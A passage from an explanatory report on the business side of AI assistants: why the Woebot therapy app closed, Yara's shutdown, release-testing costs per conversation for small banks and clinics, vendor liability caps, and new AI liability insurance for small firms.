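Another possible explanation is money. The company raised $90 million in 2021 but only $9.5 million a year later, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). In 2021 the FDA had given its treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but doesn't authorise a sale. The app charged no subscription, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. It had run for years without FDA authorisation, so the FDA's requirements don't fully explain why it had to close. More likely, the company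 needed an authorised treatment it could sell and couldn't afford to keep running a free app while it pursued one. Darcy also had an interest in blaming regulation, since the alternative explanation was a weak business.

Before Darcy gave her reasons, Refractor suggested that safety and the difficulty of delivering useful care were to blame. Both money and safety played a part at Yara, another AI therapy company. Fortune (2025) reports that the company ran out of money in July 2025 and its founder was reluctant to seek more because of safety concerns.

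Woebot's app closed more than four months before the FDA's advisory meeting on generative therapy chatbots (Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression*, 2025). Woebot Health kept nine people working on a new product outside the FDA's authority. A clinic that relies on a small supplier should plan for it to close or change direction, and secure the right to export its conversation records.

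### A small bank or clinic that buys its assistant

Testing costs about the same no matter how few customers a firm has. A small bank that uses the composing assistant for 50,000 conversations a year would spend about $66,000 without deterministic serving, including $57,000 on release testing. The total comes to $1.32 per conversation, compared with 24 cents at the larger bank. Running a dedicated copy of the model all year would add $4.80 per conversation, almost as much as having an employee answer.

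A small buyer can share this cost. Several banks that use the same supplier could pay for one set of tests, then each add cases for its own products and policies. If a buyer can't share the cost, the template or rewording design is usually the better purchase, because it needs less testing and the firm's existing staff can check the approved text.

The supplier's fee may include the model, guardrails and storage, but it may not cover the supplier's mistakes. An opinion article in American Banker says that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, while regulators still hold the bank accountable. If a clinic pays $30,000 a year, that cap would cover 100 customers who each lost $300. A buyer should negotiate a higher cap for errors that affect many customers at once, and check whether the supplier's insurance excludes AI.

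Small firms are also the market for some of the new cover. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Before buying such a policy, a clinic should ask whether it covers injury to patients, and a bank should ask whether it covers customers' financial losses.
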